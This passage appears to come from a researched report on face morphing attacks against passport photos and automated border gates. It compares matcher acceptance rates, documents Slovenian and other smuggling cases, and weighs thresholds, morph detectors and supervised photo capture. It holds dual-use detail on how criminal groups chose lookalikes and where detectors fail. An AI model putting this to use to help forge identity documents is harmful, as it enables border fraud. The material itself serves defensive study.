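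| People in the morph | ArcFace, even | ArcFace, 30% | Cognitec, even | Cognitec, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalikes | 96.9% | 90.6% | 100% | 93.1% |
| Other pairs from the lookalike collection | 80.2% | 71.1% | 60.5% | 2.3% |
| Identical twins | 70.6% | 53.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Other pairs from the twins collection | 60.4% | 52.6% | 91.8% | 22.0% |

For Cognitec, the proportions of the blend mattered a great deal for ordinary pairs but not at all for twins. This is expected geometrically, because if two people's embeddings nearly coincide, every blend of them lies close to both.

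The ArcFace results for twins are much less clear. With uneven blends, ArcFace accepted morphs of twins hardly more often than morphs of other pairs. The 70.6% for even blends is also doubtful. Cognitec accepted all of those morphs, so the share that both matchers accepted should equal ArcFace's rate. Ramachandra and colleagues give that share as 40.6%. If the lower figure is right, ArcFace accepted morphs of twins less often than morphs of other pairs. With only 16 pairs of twins and no FNMR, the study cannot show whether a matcher that handles twins better also resists morphs better.

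Ngan's suggestion is most plausible if developers tell twins apart by their skin. Hanaoka and colleagues propose comparing pores and other fine patterns, which can differ even between identical twins. They cite a patented algorithm from 2004 that could distinguish twins by skin texture. Blending disturbs these details, and a generated morph has synthetic skin, so a matcher that checked them might reject both kinds of morph. An attacker could copy one contributor's skin, but the other contributor would then be harder to match.

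The photographs would have to preserve these details. Many networks shrink or heavily compress their input to save time, which removes fine texture. Grother lists about 20 kilobytes for a passport's stored face image, compared with more than 300 for a database copy. Hanaoka and colleagues consider 120 pixels between the eyes enough for skin analysis. In their photographs from US travel and immigration processes, the median was 42 pixels, and only about one in twenty reached 120.

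## What border experience adds to the laboratory results

Police have found morphed passports in use, and some of the people carrying them had already passed automated gates. The attack therefore works outside the laboratory, but these cases are little help in judging whether newer matchers have made it easier or harder, because the public accounts don't identify the matchers or their thresholds.

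### Documented cases

The best-documented cases come from Slovenia. Matjaž Torkar, of the interior ministry's police, presented them at a NIST conference in November 2022. According to Biometric Update, they seem to have begun in 2020, when several passengers on one flight got through e-gates before a Polish border guard caught one of them. The passengers wanted refugee status in Canada and had paid between €15,000 and €30,000. *Morphing Attack Detection* (Busch, 2023) cites an earlier talk in which Torkar reported more than 40 cases at Ljubljana airport in the twelve months to September 2021. The customers were Albanian citizens, and the route ran through Vienna and Warsaw.

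Torkar explained in written answers, which NIST (2022) published after the conference, that investigators had identified the users and owners of the passports and confirmed that every photo was a morph. The crime group had compared Slovenian citizens with its customers one by one, looking for similar faces. Investigators also read the fingerprints from the chips of two passports and found that they matched the Slovenian owner. A fingerprint check at the border would therefore have exposed the customer, even if the face matcher had accepted the photo.

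Because the group searched for lookalikes, laboratory tests with carefully chosen pairs resemble these attacks more than tests with random pairs do. MMPMR may understate the danger here, since it counts only morphs that match both people. The Slovenian owner had to satisfy the passport office but, as far as the accounts show, never had to pass a gate with the morph.

An earlier German case involved only the passport office. In September 2018, activists obtained a genuine German passport with a morph of one of their members and Federica Mogherini, then the European Union's foreign policy chief (Busch, 2022).

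In Australia, suspected morphs appeared as probes rather than references. Travellers can apply for an electronic travel authority through a phone app that takes a live picture. *Operational Experiences with Biometric Attack Detection*, Prince's slides from the Australian Department of Home Affairs, describes submissions in which different travellers' faces seemed to have been merged into the head of the same man in a yellow shirt. The department could not be certain that these were morphs because it did not know how the pictures were made.

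### Why the cases do not reveal how common morphs are

Science Norway's *Manipulated photos enable two people to use the same passport* reports that border inspectors around Europe have found over 1,000 passports with morphed photos. Surveys of officials differ widely. Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing* reports that when the European research project iMARS surveyed 20 agencies in 19 countries, about half had never found a morph and the rest had found between one and five, most of them spotted by people rather than software. Biometric Update's *EAB examines biometric enrollment integrity protections against face morphing* reports that in a later survey at a NIST conference, 10 of 112 respondents said that they had seen more than 200 morphing incidents in 2024 alone. It also quotes Busch as saying that it is "impossible to answer"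 how frequent the attacks are.

A successful morphing attack leaves no record, so the morphs caught at a border don't show how many were missed. If an airport finds 40 morphs in a year, the total was about 80 if it catches half of the people who carry them, but about 4,000 if it catches one in a hundred.

For the same reason, the number of discovered cases cannot show whether gates are improving. If a new matcher accepts more morphs, fewer of the people carrying them reach an officer, so discovered cases may fall even as more attacks succeed. A rise could mean more attacks, better detection or more officers who know what a morph is.

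### Ageing, printing and the camera at the gate

Most laboratory tests compare a morph with fairly recent, clear photographs. At a border, the passport photo can be ten years old, and lighting and expression vary in the images the gate camera takes.

Venkatesh, Raja and colleagues (2020), in *On the Influence of Ageing on Face Morph Attacks*, measured the effect of time. They made landmark morphs from portraits of people who had returned to be photographed over several years. One group of 1,002 people had later pictures from one to two years after the photo in the morph, and another group of 516 had pictures from two to five years after it. The table gives the share of morphs for which every attempt by both contributors matched, at an FMR of 0.1%:

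| Share of the blend | Cognitec, 1–2 years | Cognitec, 2–5 years | Neurotechnology, 1–2 years | Neurotechnology, 2–5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 66.2% | 58.5% | 18.4% | 17.3% |
| 50% | 95.1% | 93.8% | 57.0% | 51.3% |
| 70% | 67.3% | 58.2% | 18.2% | 15.6% |

The attack succeeded less often after the longer interval in every row, by about one to nine percentage points. But the two groups contain different people, so ageing may not explain all of the difference. Five years is also only half the life of many passports. Cognitec's rates are high partly because Venkatesh and colleagues used its software to choose the pairs, selecting people whom it already matched with each other at this threshold.

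Ageing lowers genuine scores too, and the study gives no FNMR for either group, so it cannot show whether ageing affects morphs or honest travellers more. By a rough geometric estimate, an ideal morph of two unrelated people scores about 71% of the genuine score. If ageing lowers a genuine score from 0.80 to 0.50, the morph's score falls from 0.57 to 0.35. At the earlier illustrative threshold of 0.36, the honest traveller still passes and the morph just fails. An operator could not raise the threshold much further without also rejecting honest travellers with old passports.

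In written answers from the 2022 conference, Matteo Ferrara of the University of Bologna said that lighting and ageing can affect comparisons with both morphed and genuine photos, and that face matchers at border gates must be robust to them.

Printing and scanning mainly make morphs harder to detect, and usually have less effect on matchers. They hardly changed the success of StyleGAN morphs on four of the five matchers that Zhang and colleagues tested.

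Repeated attempts, by contrast, can raise a morph's chance of matching. According to Biometric Update, Ferrara explained at the same conference that gates compare several frames with the passport photo and that vendors choose among the frames in different ways. If a morph had a 60% chance of matching in one frame, its chance would rise to 94% at a gate that accepted the best of three independent frames. The real gain would be smaller because frames from the same second are far from independent.

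| Condition | Effect on the morph's score | Effect on the genuine score |
|---|---|---|
| Years between photo and crossing | Lower | Lower |
| Poor light or blur at the gate | Lower | Lower |
| Printing and scanning | Often little change, sometimes lower | Probably similar |
| Smaller share of the blend | Lower for that person | None |
| Best of several frames | Higher | Higher |

### The price of a stricter threshold

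Suppose, as an invented example, that a busy airport's gates handle 10 million crossings a year, and that in one of every 100,000 the traveller carries a morph of himself and somebody else. That makes 100 crossings with morphs. At the present threshold, the gates reject 1% of honest travellers and accept 80% of those with morphs. At a stricter threshold, they would reject 2% and accept 50%. Each year, the stricter threshold would stop 30 more travellers with morphs and reject about 100,000 more honest ones.

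The stricter threshold sends another 100,000 honest travellers to an officer and stops another 30 morphs, or about 3,300 honest travellers for each extra morph. If each check took two minutes, the airport would need about 3,300 more officer hours a year, roughly the work of two people. This seems affordable for an airport of that size, but the travellers would not arrive evenly through the year, and some would miss connections.

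The result depends heavily on the assumed rates. Marriott and colleagues found a much better trade-off for their newer matcher and midpoint morphs. If the proportional effect were the same at this airport, 48,000 extra referrals would reduce the number of morphs accepted from 80 to about two. The trade-off could be much worse than in the example if the matcher's scores for morphs and genuine pairs overlap heavily.

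When a gate rejects a traveller with a morphed passport photo, an officer still has to detect the morph, and the photo still resembles the person at the desk. A study asked 572 people, including border guards and document examiners, to judge whether document photos were morphs, and the University of Reading's *Man vs Machine* calls the results "sobering". Biometric Update reports from a talk on this line of research that performance varied widely and had little or nothing to do with how long people spent judging the photos, although practice seemed to help.

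### Adding a morph detector

The airport could instead keep its threshold and add a morph detector. Single-image detectors check the passport photo for traces of blending. In figures NIST published in August 2025, the best detected up to 100% of morphs, with false alarms on 1% of genuine photos, if they had been trained on examples from the same morphing software. On morphs from unfamiliar software, the detection rate could drop to well below 40%.

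Two-image detectors also use a trusted picture, such as the live capture at a gate. The best caught between 72% and 90% of morphs across different kinds of morphing software. Ngan and Grother explain that these detectors are more consistent because they usually build on face recognition and compare identity information instead of relying on the marks that one morphing program leaves.

In one morph detector that Busch describes, ArcFace turns the passport photo and the live capture into embeddings of 512 numbers each, and a trained classifier uses both to judge whether the passport photo is a morph. A matcher reduces the same embeddings to a single score. An honest traveller who has aged may get the same score as somebody with a morph, but their pairs of embeddings may differ in ways that the classifier can learn. A network that represents faces more precisely could therefore improve the detector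 even while the matcher built on it still accepts morphs.

Reported detection rates for a leading two-image detector have risen a little. *Updates on Face Morphing* (Ngan, 2024) reported that the detector missed 36% of morphs, and so caught 64%, with false alarms on 1% of genuine photos. In May 2026, according to Biometric Update, Ngan said it caught roughly 72% at the same false alarm rate. The two figures may not come from the same set of morphs.

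If the airport in the example ran the 2026 detector on everyone whom its matcher accepted, the results would be as follows, assuming that the two programs make their mistakes independently:

| | Honest travellers sent to an officer | Travellers with morphs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Present threshold | 100,000 | 80 |
| Stricter threshold | 200,000 | 50 |
| Present threshold with detector | 199,000 | 22 |

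The detector stops almost twice as many additional morphs as the stricter threshold, 58 against 30, for nearly the same number of referrals. With the trade-off that Marriott and colleagues measured, the stricter threshold would be much better than the detector. An airport can find out which trade-off applies only by testing its own matcher on morphs. The frequency of morphs is unknown, but it does not affect this choice. If morphs were ten times as common, both measures would stop ten times as many for almost the same number of false alarms. The frequency matters for deciding whether either measure is worth adopting.

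Even this detector would falsely flag about 1,700 honest travellers for every morph it caught. NIST's public ranking of detectors, last updated in January 2026, uses a stricter false alarm rate of 0.3%. At that rate, false alarms at the airport would fall from 99,000 to about 30,000, but the detector would miss more morphs.

Ngan suggested in 2026 that agencies first run detectors "behind the scenes" and investigate the flagged cases afterwards. Such a trial would not delay anyone and could give a better estimate of how common morphs are, because the agency would know roughly what share of them its detector misses. The investigators would still need a way to confirm each case, which the Australian officials lacked.

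Ngan and Grother describe how an officer could do this after a detector has flagged a passport. The officer takes a new, high-quality portrait of the traveller and runs the matcher on three pairs of images: the passport photo with the gate picture, the passport photo with the new portrait, and the gate picture with the new portrait. For an honest traveller, the scores should normally rise in that order. If the passport is fairly new and the high-quality portrait still scores much lower against its photo than two pictures of one person usually do, poor lighting and ageing are not convincing explanations. Earlier passport photos or the fingerprints in the chip could then settle the matter.

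### Matcher and detector together

The assumption of independent mistakes is doubtful, and few researchers have tested complete systems. Panzino, la Cava and colleagues studied a two-step sequence in *Evaluating the Integration of Morph Attack Detection in Automated Face Recognition Systems* (2024). A single-image detector screens the document photo, then a matcher compares it with the traveller. They used four detectors, two older matchers and two sets of morphs made from the London portraits. FRLL-Morphs came from four morphing tools, and AMSL contained high-quality landmark morphs.

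Before adding any detector, they measured what it would cost to stop morphs with the threshold alone:

| Matcher and morphs | Morph comparisons accepted at an FNMR of 1% | FNMR needed to accept only 1% |
|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, FRLL-Morphs | 1.92% | 2.75% |
| VGGFace, FRLL-Morphs | 2.72% | 3.50% |
| FaceNet, AMSL | 5.14% | 4.50% |
| VGGFace, AMSL | 3.64% | 8.00% |

FaceNet was much better than VGGFace at rejecting strangers. At an FNMR of 1%, it accepted about 0.03% of them, while VGGFace accepted about 0.5%. To hold morph acceptance to 1%, FaceNet had to reject 2.75% of genuine pairs and VGGFace 3.50%. This is further but weak evidence that a more accurate matcher can be safer if the operator sets the threshold with morphs in mind. Each of the ten rounds of testing had only 20 genuine comparisons, so the gap between the two rejection rates amounts to one or two comparisons in all. At an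 FNMR of 1%, FaceNet also accepted more of the AMSL morphs than VGGFace did.

Panzino and colleagues then estimated the equal error rate of each combination, counting people with morphs among the impostors. For FaceNet and a detector that used the VGG19 network, the results were:

| Share of morphs that the detector may miss | FRLL-Morphs | AMSL |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 49.5% |
| 10% | 2.0% | 13.2% |
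| 20% | 2.0% | 6.8% |

The combination of detector and matcher worked better when the detector was less strict. A detector that must catch 99% of difficult morphs also flags many genuine photos, and the matcher cannot undo those rejections. If the detector is allowed to miss some morphs, the matcher can still stop some of those. The choice of matcher also mattered. On AMSL, no combination with VGGFace had an error rate below 45%.

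All of these combined rates come from a simulation based on the separate error curves of the detector and the matcher. When Panzino and colleagues checked the simulation against real combinations, it underestimated the share of accepted morphs by about seven percentage points on average over the range of FNMRs they considered usable, so real systems would perform worse than these rates.

They also found that realistic GAN morphs more often fooled the detectors, while crude landmark morphs more often fooled the matchers. This difference may not last, because generators such as Arc2Morph produce faces that have no blending marks and also match both contributors. An operator should therefore not rely on one program to catch what the other misses.

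### Taking the photograph under supervision

Live enrolment, in which the passport office takes the photograph itself, keeps morphs out of new passports however accurate the matcher at the border is. Ngan said in November 2024 that Norway and Sweden already did this and that Germany would follow in 2025. Germany has since introduced its requirement. Busch had also named Hungary in 2023, and other countries may have adopted the practice too. Finland and France instead rely on certified photographers. The United States still accepted photos from applicants at the time of Ngan's talk.

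Germany's requirement did not close every gap at once. According to Biometric Update, about 5,500 locations have a device from the state-owned printer Bundesdruckerei that takes up to 30 images in one second and selects the best. Staff must be able to see such devices at all times. But in August 2025, only about half of the photographs came from cameras on site. The rest came from digital cameras, scans or the cloud, and their security depends on who took them and how they reached the office. Ngan and Grother recommend that unattended booths check that a live person is present, because an applicant could otherwise hold up a tablet showing a morph.

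Passports with morphed photographs issued before a country changes its rules can remain in use for up to ten years, and the country's border gates also receive passports from countries without live enrolment. Ngan and Grother suggest that gates could skip morph detection for passports from countries with supervised capture. That would spare many honest travellers a false alarm, but a gate would also have to check the date of issue, because a German passport from early 2024 may still contain a photograph that the applicant supplied.
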